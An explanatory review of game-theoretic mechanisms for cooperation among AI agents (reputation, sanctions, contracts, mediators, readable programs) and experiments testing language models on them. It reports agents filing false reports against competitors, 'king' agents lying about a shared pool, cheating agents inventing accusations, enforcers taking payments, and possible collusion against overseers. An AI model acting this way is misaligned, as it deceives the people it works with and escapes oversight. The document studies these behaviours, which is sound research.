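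Each agent cooperates until it meets a defector, and from then on it defects on everyone. One defection therefore spreads, and the number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first. In a community of 100, nearly everyone is defecting after about ten rounds, and a community a thousand times larger needs only about ten more. The original defector soon meets partners who defect on it, and if it cares enough about the future, this loss outweighs the gain of g.

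An agent that has just been cheated may have no reason to carry out the threat to defect. Few others are infected at that stage, so it may do better to go on cooperating and slow the spread. Kandori assumed that l, the loss from cooperating with a defector, is large enough that an agent won't risk cooperating with a partner who might be infected. Pei notes that l has to be implausibly large in a big community.

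Glenn Ellison improved on this in 1994 by adding a public random draw after each round, which sometimes triggers an amnesty that returns everyone to cooperating. He set the odds so that the punishment is only just severe enough to deter a first defection. Once defection is spreading, one more defector makes less difference, so a cheated agent no longer gains by continuing to cooperate to slow the spread. The amnesties also let a community recover from accidental defections, as long as these are rare enough for a community of its size.

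Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that in a large anonymous population where each agent has some chance of always defecting, every equilibrium comes close to universal defection, even with repeated dealings and no matter how patient the agents are. Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a 1% chance of being permanently faulty. About 100 will be faulty, give or take 10. If a healthy agent also defects in every round, the group behaves as if it had one more faulty member, and nobody can detect the difference. Every healthy agent therefore has almost nothing to lose by defecting.

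Agents that can recognise their partners could treat each relationship as a separate game, but this works only if each pair meets often. Otherwise, agents need to hear about defectors from others. Wolitzky describes a remedy resembling gossip, in which partners tell each other what they know about everyone else before they play. The amount of information each agent receives then grows with the population, and cooperation becomes possible again. Software agents can exchange such reports easily, though a reporter may lie, as the deceptive witness did in Yan and colleagues' experiment.

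Cooperation that depends on news of defections may also collapse suddenly. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a 2015 model by Catherine Moon and Conitzer in which players on a social network learn of defections through their neighbours. As conditions gradually changed, the largest set of players able to sustain cooperation went abruptly from everybody to nobody.

### What a record has to show

Online marketplaces replace gossip with a public record of each trader. But if agents punish by defecting, a record that lists only past actions doesn't distinguish an agent that cheated a cooperator from one that punished a cheat.

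Suppose each defection on an agent's record reduces its later payoffs by c. To keep the agent from exploiting cooperators, c must be at least g, the gain from doing so. But the agent must also be willing to defect on known cheats. It loses l by cooperating with a cheat, so it will defect only if c is no more than l. If g is greater than l, no value of c meets both conditions. Wolitzky reports that universal defection is then the only strict equilibrium, meaning one in which any agent that deviates is worse off.

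A record that also shows what the partner did solves this problem. Under one such rule, an agent is in good standing as long as all its past encounters ended in mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Two agents in good standing cooperate with each other, and any encounter that involves an agent in bad standing ends in mutual defection. An agent can therefore punish a cheat without losing its good standing. The rule is crude, because the victim of a first defection also loses its good standing, but in equilibrium nobody defects first. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, found that records of both sides' actions can support any behaviour that gives agents more than their guaranteed minimum, while records of only an agent's own actions support a smaller range of behaviour.

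Agents could also punish by refusing to deal. No agent is tempted to turn away a reliable partner, so a refusal needs no justification, and a plain list of the agent's own actions can be enough. AI agents can punish this way if they can decline jobs from partners with bad records.

More detailed records can even undermine cooperation. V. Bhaskar and Caroline Thomas studied lenders who see only a borrower's recent history. Suppose they see whether it repaid each of its last five loans. A borrower whose only default was five loans ago will have a clean record once it repays the next one, so it has as much reason to repay as a borrower that never defaulted, and lenders have no reason to refuse it. Lenders therefore ignore the fifth entry. The same reasoning then applies to the fourth, and so on until no entry matters. Cooperation returns if lenders learn only whether there was any default among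 the last five loans. The same could apply to agents that read only the latest part of a log.

Someone also has to fill in the record honestly. On eBay in 2006 and 2007, sellers often answered a buyer's bad rating with one of their own, which gave buyers a reason not to report bad experiences. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers bad ratings.

### Cheap new identities

A bad record doesn't deter cheats who can escape it by taking a new name. Friedman and Resnick studied this problem as it was becoming common on the internet, in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms* (2001). They found that a good deal of cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members, because a cheat who returns under a new name has to go through that treatment again.

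In the public goods game with a hundred agents and r = 1.5, an agent gains 0.985 by defecting, and loses 0.5 for each round in which the others don't cooperate with it. A defector that returns under a new name must therefore miss at least two rounds of cooperation to cancel its gain. The group can't tell it from an honest newcomer, so honest newcomers must miss those rounds too. Wolitzky adds that if mistakes sometimes happen, easily replaced identities limit the payoff the community can achieve, even if its members are extremely patient.

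*Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of seminar slides on Friedman and Resnick's work, also covers payments for identifiers and commitments to keep a single one. A cheat that keeps changing its name pays an entry fee each time, while an honest agent pays it only once.

The problem is more serious for AI agents, because an operator can rename, copy or reset them with almost no effort. Conitzer and Oesterheld observe that copying is normal for software, so a hundred copies might all use the name of an agent that earned a good record, and any of them could cheat under that name. An operator could also run agents under a hundred different names and have them vouch for one another.

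Resetting undermines the folk theorem more directly. If an operator wipes an agent's memory and gives it a new name after every task, nothing the others do later can affect that agent. Its continuation probability is effectively zero, unless its goal includes what happens to its successors. The operator remains, though, and can lose business if its agents' defections are recorded under its name. Records of AI agents therefore probably need to identify the operator as well as the agent, so that a defection harms whoever decides how the agents behave.

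### Experiments on repetition and visibility

Repetition alone has produced only modest cooperation among small language models. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) ran tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with six agents that all used the same model, though they described the tournament as large-scale. Agents got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and its partner got nothing. Tonini and Galke called the moves "action a" and "action b" in the prompts to avoid biasing the models towards either.

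When each agent tried to maximise its own score, Qwen3 cooperated in 22% of moves, Phi-4 in 21% and Cogito in 50%. When the researchers divided the agents into two teams of three and told them to aim for a high team score as well, cooperation rose to 32%, 43% and 55%. Tonini and Galke attribute the increase to rivalry between groups combined with repeated contact. But the instructions also gave each agent a direct reason to help its teammates, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rivalry.

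These payoffs would support cooperation under grim trigger if δ were at least 0.5. However, either player could end a match after any round, and matches had a maximum length, so an agent could defect and leave before its partner responded. Low cooperation under these rules therefore doesn't contradict the folk theorem. High cooperation doesn't necessarily show good strategy either, since Cogito cooperated most but did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game.

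Letting agents see more of one another's past actions can reduce cooperation. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten identical agents running the small model Qwen2.5 7B play six different games for 20 rounds each. By default, an agent saw its own history and an anonymous summary of the group's last result. The researchers then added between 0 and 90 links, each showing one agent the past actions of one other. With 90 links, every agent saw the past actions of all the others. The table gives the group's total welfare, with later rounds counting for slightly less. Scores are comparable only within a game.

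| Game | Own interest conflicts with the group's | Welfare with no links | Welfare with 90 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying an unknown option that may benefit all | Mostly no | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Guessing numbers that add up to a hidden target | Mostly no | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| Joint hunt that needs all ten agents | Mostly no | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| Public goods game | Yes | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Public goods game with a minimum total | Yes | 3,628 | 2,793 |
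| Visiting a bar that is pleasant only if uncrowded | Yes | 192 | 125 |

The trend was statistically significant in every game except the joint hunt, in which the agents already did well without links.

In the public goods game, each agent had 20 tokens per round and the multiplier was 5. The welfare figures imply that agents contributed about 66% of their tokens with no links and 29% when links showed them everyone's contributions. Grim trigger could have sustained full contributions at any δ above 0.11, and the prompt told the agents that they would play many rounds with the same group. Even without links, they learned how far the pool had fallen short of its maximum, which is all grim trigger requires. The links showed who had given less, but an agent could respond only by cutting its own contribution, which hurt everyone.

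The agents seem to have used the extra information mainly to imitate. In five of the six games, they moved towards the actions of the agents they could see, and in the bar game they moved away from them. With this model, imitation mostly spread low contributions, though it could have spread high ones as easily. A stronger model might use the same information to cooperate conditionally. Ilami and Heydari caution that their results cover only one model.

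Ilami and Heydari also compared ways of arranging 40 links between agents. In the three games with conflicting interests, the worst arrangement was two tight clusters joined by a bridge, where group welfare was 13% to 33% lower than in the best arrangement. In many evolutionary models, clusters protect cooperators, because cooperators that mostly meet one another earn more and their strategy spreads. These agents didn't copy the highest earners, and they couldn't see anyone's earnings through the links. The researchers' preferred explanation is that low contributions took hold within each cluster, and too little information crossed the bridge to correct them.

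## Who punishes defectors, and why would they bother?

Ending cooperation to punish a defector also hurts every other member, as it did in Ilami and Heydari's public goods game. If agents can fine the defector directly, the rest can keep contributing.

A fine also deters defection when agents interact only once. An agent in the public goods game gains 1 − r/n by defecting, which is always less than 1, so a guaranteed fine of 1 unit is enough in a group of any size. An agent that fails to contribute by accident pays one fine, and cooperation continues. The difficulty is that someone has to impose the fine.

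### What a fine costs

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter studied punishment in 2000 with a four-player game that *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) adapts for language models. Each player gets 20 credits, and each credit contributed returns 0.4 credits to every player. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32. If one keeps all its credits instead, it ends up with 44 and the others with 24. Suppose each contributor can then pay 3 credits to take 9 from the defector.

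| Contributors who punish | Defector's payoff | Payoff of a contributor who punishes | Payoff of a contributor who doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | – | 24 |
| 1 | 35 | 21 | 24 |
| 2 | 26 | 21 | 24 |
| 3 | 17 | 21 | – |

The defector would have received 32 credits by contributing, so contributing is the better choice if at least two others punish. But a contributor always loses 3 credits by punishing. In a single round, selfish agents won't punish, and a defector that knows this can expect no punishment. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem. Punishment is itself a public good, and each member would rather leave it to the others.

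Repeating the game can make punishment worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will punish. Suppose that once fines make defecting less profitable than contributing, the defector contributes in every later round, which gives each of the others 8 more credits per round. If exactly one other agent is punishing, a second punisher pays 3 credits once and gains 8 in every later round, so punishing is worthwhile if the probability of another round is above about 0.27. If two others are punishing, a third fine changes nothing. If nobody else is, a single fine wastes 3 credits, because the defector still gets 35, more than the 32 it would get by contributing. The group can therefore settle into an equilibrium in which two agents punish and the third free-rides, or one in which nobody punishes.

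People often punish defectors even when they gain nothing material from it. In a 2002 experiment, Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups every round so that nobody met the same person twice, and participants still paid to punish low contributors. Fehr and Gächter attributed this to anger. AI agents may have no such impulse, so a designer can't rely on it to make them punish defectors.

### Getting someone to pay

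One answer is to punish those who don't punish. In the example, an agent that saves 3 credits by not fining a defector would then lose 9 to each member who fines it. A single rule can cover this and every further level of punishment: members fine anyone who broke the rule last time, including by failing to fine. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1992 that such a rule can sustain cooperation in large groups, but also almost any other behavior. If members fine anyone who fails to praise the leader or to join in the fining, each does best to comply, even if all of them would be better off without the rule.

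A common fund makes it easier to see who is free-riding on enforcement. When individuals impose the fines, an agent that would never punish looks like any other until someone defects. When members have to pay into a fund before each round, the group learns at once who hasn't paid. In a 2010 model by Karl Sigmund and colleagues, the fund beat individual punishment if it also fined members who didn't pay in, and lost otherwise. But members have to pay for the fund even when everyone cooperates. In the example, a fund of 6 credits per round would cost each member 1.5, leaving 30.5 instead of 32.

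An agent can punish a defector without loss to itself by refusing to help it. Panchanathan and Boyd (2004) modelled a group whose members contribute to a public good and also help one another individually. A member that doesn't contribute loses its good standing, and the others stop helping it. Each refusal saves the refuser the effort of helping, so nobody is tempted to leave the punishment to others. This works only if losing the help outweighs the gain from defecting.

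Agents might also choose for themselves whether to live under sanctions. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) let people choose each round between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group without sanctions. Participants preferred the second at first, but by the end 92.9% chose the first. A few willing punishers can start such a migration. Once they have raised contributions, there is little left to punish, and their community earns more than the other. (Payments agreed in advance can do some of the same work as fines.)

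### Fines that hit the wrong agents

People with the power to fine others can use it against cooperators. When Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a public goods game in 16 cities around the world, participants in some cities punished high contributors about as much as low ones.

AI agents can abuse enforcement to remove competitors. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated agents that marketed products on social media, ran rival chatbots or fished a shared lake. Half of each population followed the rules and half was misaligned. Any agent could report another for breaking a rule, and in the simplest version a report immediately removed its target. Ye and Steinhardt had fine-tuned some of the misaligned agents only on bad advice and insecure code, neither of which involved reporting, but these agents still filed false reports against competitors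 in the marketing and chatbot simulations. Honest agents disappeared almost as fast as misaligned ones. In the lake simulation, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate. Overfishing reduces everyone's future catch, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting the agents that actually overfish.

If one agent does all the punishing, it matters whose interests that agent serves. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, ran 4,320 games in which five agents played 15 rounds under a fixed leader. The leader gave up nothing by imposing fines, so there was no second-order problem. In some games, members could also offer the leader payments. Averaged over the settings, a group would earn 125 points per round if everyone contributed fully and 50 if nobody contributed or paid a fine.

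When the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, leaders pursuing only their own payoff fined free-riders 7.7 points on average, but only 1.8 if the free-rider had offered a payment. Leaders told to put the group's earnings first showed the same bias, with average fines of 2.3 and 0.7. Allowing payments lowered group earnings by 5.5% to 8.4%, depending on the leader's instructions. Making contributions, offers and fines public increased the loss to between 8.4% and 20.2%. Members offered three to four times as much as before, apparently because they could now see that paying worked. But a member whose offer the leader declined tended to contribute more in the next round.

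In Claude Haiku 5.5 groups, members almost never offered payments, but leaders often fined too heavily, which used up part of the gains from cooperation. An enforcer therefore has to be hard to bribe and good at judging how large a fine should be. Letting members elect their leader might help with both, but it also gives the leader a reason to court votes.

### What long-lived commons share

Some human communities have kept enforcement going for centuries. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied them in *Governing the Commons* (1990), which covers shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems, the oldest of which had lasted more than a thousand years. They had several features in common:

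- It was clear who belonged and what they could use. In the Swiss village of Törbel, buying land didn't give an outsider the right to graze cows on the common pasture.
- Members, or people accountable to them, did the monitoring.
- Penalties started small and rose with repeated or serious offences.
- Members could settle disputes quickly and cheaply. Farmers around Valencia took theirs to a water court that met every Thursday outside the cathedral.

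Ostrom lists eight principles in all. The others include fitting rules to local conditions and giving the people who live under them a say in changing them.

These arrangements reduce the second-order problem by making enforcement easy or profitable. In Törbel, the official who caught people grazing too many cows kept half of each fine. Farmers in Spanish irrigation systems took water in turn, so the next in line was already at the canal and had good reason to notice if a neighbour ran over time. Small first fines also make sense if most members will comply as long as others do. They show that somebody is watching, without driving out a person who broke a rule in an emergency.

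Ostrom studied failures as well as successes, but field cases like these can't prove that the principles caused the communities to last. In 2010, Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies and found the principles well supported on the whole.

Of these conditions, clear membership is the hardest for AI agents to meet in open networks, where an agent can return under a new name. A company that runs all the agents can keep a list of them. Monitoring is easy where the system logs every action, but someone still has to interpret the log and report honestly. Ye and Steinhardt's fishing agents did so because, like the Spanish farmers, they had a stake in stopping the offence.

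Graduated penalties are easy to program. Ye and Steinhardt tried giving each agent a reliability score that fell more steeply with each additional false report. Their best mechanism removed half as many honest agents as their simplest one while catching the same share of misaligned agents.

Agents can also make their own rules. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) had coding agents, each with its own deadline, negotiate for time on a single shared machine. Over a series of tasks, agents running newer frontier models developed lasting commitments based on reciprocity and reputation, and sometimes gave up an immediate advantage to keep an earlier deal. These commitments required memory that carried over between tasks. Some agents also formed coalitions that favoured a partner over others with an equal claim, so the rules agents make for themselves aren't necessarily fair.

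### Experiments with talk, fines and courts

Early language models struggled to manage a commons. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource for 12 months. In one version, the resource is a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The fish left after each month's catch double, up to that limit, so the agents can take a total of 50 tons a month from a full lake without depleting it. Each agent chooses its catch privately, then all the agents see the catches and can discuss them, but they can't fine one another.

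GPT-4o did best of the fifteen models, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Most of the others usually exhausted it in the first month or two. When a selfish newcomer joined four established agents, GPT-4o's rate fell to 33.3%. Piatti and colleagues think most models failed because they didn't foresee the long-term effects of their catches. Prompting agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did made the resource last significantly longer, which supports this explanation. A fine wouldn't necessarily help an agent that doesn't realise it is overfishing.

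*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced sanctions by adapting Gürerk's experiment. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group with or without sanctions and decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute. The group's pool grew by a factor of 1.6. Members of the sanctioning group could then spend 1 token to add 1 token to another member's total or remove 3. The table compares people in the original experiment with six of the nine model versions. Free-riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

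| Players | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free-riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (at the end) | near 0% (at the end) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
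| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that models trained to reason step by step cooperate less. o1-mini mostly chose the group without sanctions, and its written reasoning included the point that contributing nothing there would maximise its own payoff. But heavy free-riding occurred mainly in the two o1 models, and o3-mini at medium reasoning didn't free-ride at all. The figures for o1-preview and o3-mini at high reasoning also come from single runs.

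Every model used rewards more than punishments, while people did the opposite. The most cooperative models had almost no free-riders to punish, so the experiment doesn't show whether those models would have paid to stop one.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) reports a simulation in which dedicated defectors join a market. Eighteen agents running DeepSeek-V3 bartered three kinds of goods over 200 rounds, and an agent could accept the other side's goods and deliver nothing. The agents were told to care only about their own utility, and they could always talk to one another. From round 51, programs that always cheated joined in batches, until they made up 16 of the 34 traders. Ng and Shen compared talk alone with seven formal mechanisms. The table gives the average utility of an honest agent.

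| Mechanism | How it works | Rounds 1–50 (no cheats) | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out a trade if both sides hand it over | 359 | 1,556 |
| Choice of partners | Agents cut ties with defectors and seek new partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| Outside regulator | A program watches all trades and imposes escalating penalties | 318 | 1,288 |
| Talk alone | No formal mechanism | 318 | 1,209 |
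| Contracts | Both sides sign, and a breach costs 6 | 271 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone sees a score for each trader | 283 | 1,105 |
| Court | A complaint costs 1, and a guilty defendant pays 5 | 206 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | An agent pays 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 685 |

This market kept working with talk alone, and only three of the seven mechanisms improved on that. The best two let honest agents avoid being cheated at little or no cost, and the regulator saved them the cost of punishing cheats. Contracts slowed trade so much that agents completed 2,717 deals, compared with 12,563 with talk alone.

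Ng and Shen attribute the poor result for costly sanctions to free-riding on punishment, but that can't be the whole explanation. If nobody had bought any sanctions, the market should have done about as well as with talk alone, yet it did 41% worse even before the first cheat arrived. Honest agents may have been punishing one another, or trading less for fear of being punished.

Ng and Shen then attacked the mediated market with language-model agents that cheated. The most damaging ones flooded the market with bogus offers and cited real trades while inventing sinister motives for them that honest agents couldn't disprove. The market survived, but honest agents' utility fell by 13.3%. The crudest version of the attack raised utility by 14%. With only one run per condition, differences of this size could be due to chance.

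### An agent too powerful to punish

Sanctions deter only agents that others can punish. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) tested language models in a game based on an experiment that Ostrom and two colleagues ran with people. Four agents share a pool of $120 for 12 rounds. Each can take up to $30 a round, and what remains doubles, up to the original $120. In the "boss" version, one agent chooses after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last, but can take everything that is left. In the harshest version, the king also tells the others how much the pool contains, and can lie. The weaker agents cannot fine anyone in any version.

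Across eleven models, the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds was 34.5% lower with a boss than with equal power, 72.7% lower with a king, and 87.3% lower with a king that could lie. In the six models for which Borah counted the lies, kings misreported the pool in 108 of 115 rounds. GPT-5 preserved the pool in all five runs with equal power and all five with a boss, but in none with a king. GPT-4o preserved it in all five runs even with a king, so power alone doesn't determine the outcome. Replacing the word "king" with "Agent D" made no real difference in the two models Borah retested, which suggests that the agents were responding to the power itself rather than playing a role.

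### Newer models

Newer models look much better than those of 2024 at preserving a commons among equals, though part of the improvement comes from easier games. GPT-5 and o3 preserved Borah's pool in every run with equal power, but so did GPT-4o, which had preserved the resource in only 53.3% of its GovSim runs. Borah's game limits what each agent can take and pays everyone a share of what remains. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on rewards shared by whole teams of agents. In a fishing game, its agents never exhausted the stock, but they knew the sustainable quota, which GovSim's agents had to work out.

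The 2025 finding that reasoning models free-ride doesn't hold in general. In Baltaji and Varshney's games without payments, members running GPT-5.6 Luna, a reasoning model, contributed about 7.5 of their 10 points under a leader that pursued only its own payoff. They cooperated less when they could pay the leader to overlook free-riding.

Cooperation can depend heavily on enforcement, even in a model trained on shared rewards. In a public goods game where agents could punish one another, Zarov and colleagues' model contributed 94% to 97% of its endowment throughout training. Without punishment, its contributions peaked at 81%, fell to 31% with further training and recovered only to between 50% and 53%. The share of runs without punishment in which nobody contributed in the final round rose from 23% at the peak to 71% later in training.

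## Can contracts, mediators or readable code make cooperation the selfish choice?

Fines punish an agent after it defects, but agents can also bind themselves beforehand so that defecting isn't in their interest. Contracts, mediators and readable programs are all ways to do this, and they are easiest to compare on a single prisoner's dilemma.

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
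| Payoff from cooperating | 2 | 0 |
| Payoff from defecting | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns an agent 1 more whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate.

### Contracts

Suppose both agents sign a contract under which a lone defector pays its victim t, and neither pays anything if both cooperate. If the other agent cooperates, defecting earns 3 − t and cooperating earns 2. If the other agent defects, cooperating earns t and defecting earns 1. In both cases, cooperating is equally good if t is 1 and strictly better if t is larger.

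*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a contract that works for any number of agents, in which each cooperator collects a payment m from every other agent. In the three-player public goods game with r = 1.5, an agent gains 0.5 by defecting, so contributing is better if 2m is more than 0.5. With a hundred agents, a payment of 0.01 from each of the other 99 is enough. If everyone contributes, the payments cancel out.

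Getting a hundred agents to sign is harder, because an agent that stays out while the other 99 sign and contribute gets 2.485, compared with 1.5 if it signs too. The contract should therefore take effect only if everybody signs, but then a single stubborn or faulty agent can block it.

A contract also works only if someone can verify what each agent did and collect payment from defectors, and if defectors are able to pay. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that compensation uses up an agent's funds, a cost that most comparisons of mechanisms leave out.

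One-sided promises of payment are less reliable than contracts that both agents sign. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that one-sided promises can fail to bring about cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a lone defector gets 3.5 instead of 3. An agent can then defect and promise its partner slightly more than 1 for cooperating. The partner does better by cooperating than by defecting, and the agent keeps almost 2.5, more than it would get from mutual cooperation. With the original payoff of 3, this strategy would gain it nothing. If payments take effect only when both agents agree, the partner can hold out for mutual cooperation.

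### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that agents may allow to choose for them, according to a publicly known plan. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator cooperates on behalf of both agents if both delegate. If only one delegates, the mediator defects on that agent's behalf.

When the other agent has delegated, an agent gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting on its own. When the other agent hasn't delegated, the mediator defects, as a selfish agent would have done anyway. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, and sometimes better.

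Mediation requires no payments, and the mediator only has to know which agents have delegated their choices to it. But the agents must trust it to follow its plan, and they must actually give up control. An agent that delegates its choice but keeps a second set of passwords could still defect.

Like grim trigger, a plan that requires every agent to delegate is fragile in a large group, because one agent's mistake is enough to undo it. The mediator could instead contribute on behalf of its clients whenever at least 95 agents delegate. If exactly 95 do, in the public goods game with r = 1.5, each client gets 1.425 and has no reason to leave, because its departure would end cooperation. But the five outsiders get 2.425 each, so agents would compete to be among them.

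### Programs that read each other

Agents can also make commitments by submitting programs that act for them and can read each other's code before choosing. If neither agent could gain by submitting a different program, the two programs form a program equilibrium, a concept Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004.

The simplest such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this idea back to 1984. If both agents submit this program, each gets 2. An agent that submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other agent's program defects. But the program also defects against one that would behave the same way if their code differs by even a comma.

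A more tolerant program could run the other to see what it does. But if both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, without end. To prevent this, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program in 2019 that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. With ε at 0.1, the chain of simulations stops after ten runs on average. An agent that always defects against this program gets 1.2 on average, while one that always cooperates gets 2. With three or more agents, each run may start several others, so the simulations can multiply faster than they stop.

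Programs can also make their cooperation depend on a proof. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe a program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Other programs can't exploit it as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

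Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each needs a proof that the other will find a proof. The argument relies on Löb's theorem, which states that if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. If there is a short enough proof that both programs cooperate, both will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this, so by a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, it can also prove that both cooperate. The programs find that proof and cooperate.

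No one can yet prove much about what a large language model will do, but language models can write short programs to act for them and read the programs of others. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with comments and revealing names removed, and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time.

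Judging the other agent correctly 88% of the time could be enough to deter simple defection. At that accuracy, two conditional cooperators average a payoff of 1.88 each, while a plain defector facing one of them averages 1.24. A program written to mislead its readers might do better than the plain defector. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games, agents running Kimi K2 didn't score much more than their opponents when told to deceive them, though the opponents were running the same model.

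All of this assumes that the program an agent shows is the one that runs. An operator could publish a cooperative program and run another, so other agents need proof from somebody they trust, such as the company that hosts the agents. For a language-model agent, the proof would have to cover the model, its instructions and its tools. Partial knowledge of another agent's program can also help. In experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that programs could sustain more cooperation when they learned more about one another. They see this as a danger as well as a benefit, because the agents might be colluding against their overseers.

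### The same models under different mechanisms

In CoopEval (ICML 2026), Tewolde and colleagues compare contracts and mediators with repetition and reputation. They prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation in theory, then test how well language models use them.

Their theorem applies to any outcome that every agent prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the original game. With a contract or a mediator, agents can get that outcome's payoffs in an equilibrium where all threats are credible. Repetition or a sufficiently detailed reputation system also makes this possible if the continuation probability is high enough. The proofs all resemble the grim trigger argument for repeated games, with a return to the old equilibrium as the threat. The theorem doesn't rule out bad outcomes, such as an equilibrium where all agents reject every contract and defect because they expect the others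 to do the same.

The experiment used four social dilemmas:

- The prisoner's dilemma above.
- The public goods game with three players and r = 1.5.
- The traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. Each seller gains by undercutting the other by one step, until both are at 2.
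- A trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns.

Six models played in every combination: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each model was instructed to maximise its own points, and the prompts used neutral labels for the moves. The models made more than 50,000 decisions.

In the repeated games, δ was 0.8 and agents saw the last three rounds. Grim trigger needs a δ of only 0.5 to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. In the reputation games, agents changed partners every round. One version showed each agent its partner's recent rounds, and a fuller version added the recent rounds of that partner's earlier partners, and so on. For mediation and contracts, every agent proposed a design, the agents voted, and each then chose whether to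 use the winning design.

The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The figures for individual games are Tewolde and colleagues' payoffs converted to this scale.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | All four | All four, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
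| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, simple | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, fuller | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it used reasoning. When a mechanism was available, the models most often justified their choices by their own payoff, so they treated cooperation as the selfish choice.

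The last column shows what happens if users switch to the models that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of all six models and ran 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, in which models that earn more than average become more common. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o died out and payoffs fell almost to zero. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that cooperated well took over. The reputation games had no comparable figure because partners kept changing. No model learned anything new during the simulation, so the near-perfect scores don't show that the mechanisms would withstand an agent trained to exploit them.

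### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

The theorem guarantees that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but the agents still have to find it. A good contract makes this easy because an agent that has signed it doesn't have to predict what the others will do. In the public goods game, 94% of the contracts that models proposed made contributing at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did.

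A mediator needs all the agents to delegate, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often didn't. Mediation's score fell from 0.83 with two players to 0.47 in the three-player public goods game, probably largely for this reason, although the proposed mediators were also worse in that game. Contracts scored about as well with three players as with two. Mediation caught up once selection had made the models that failed to delegate rare.

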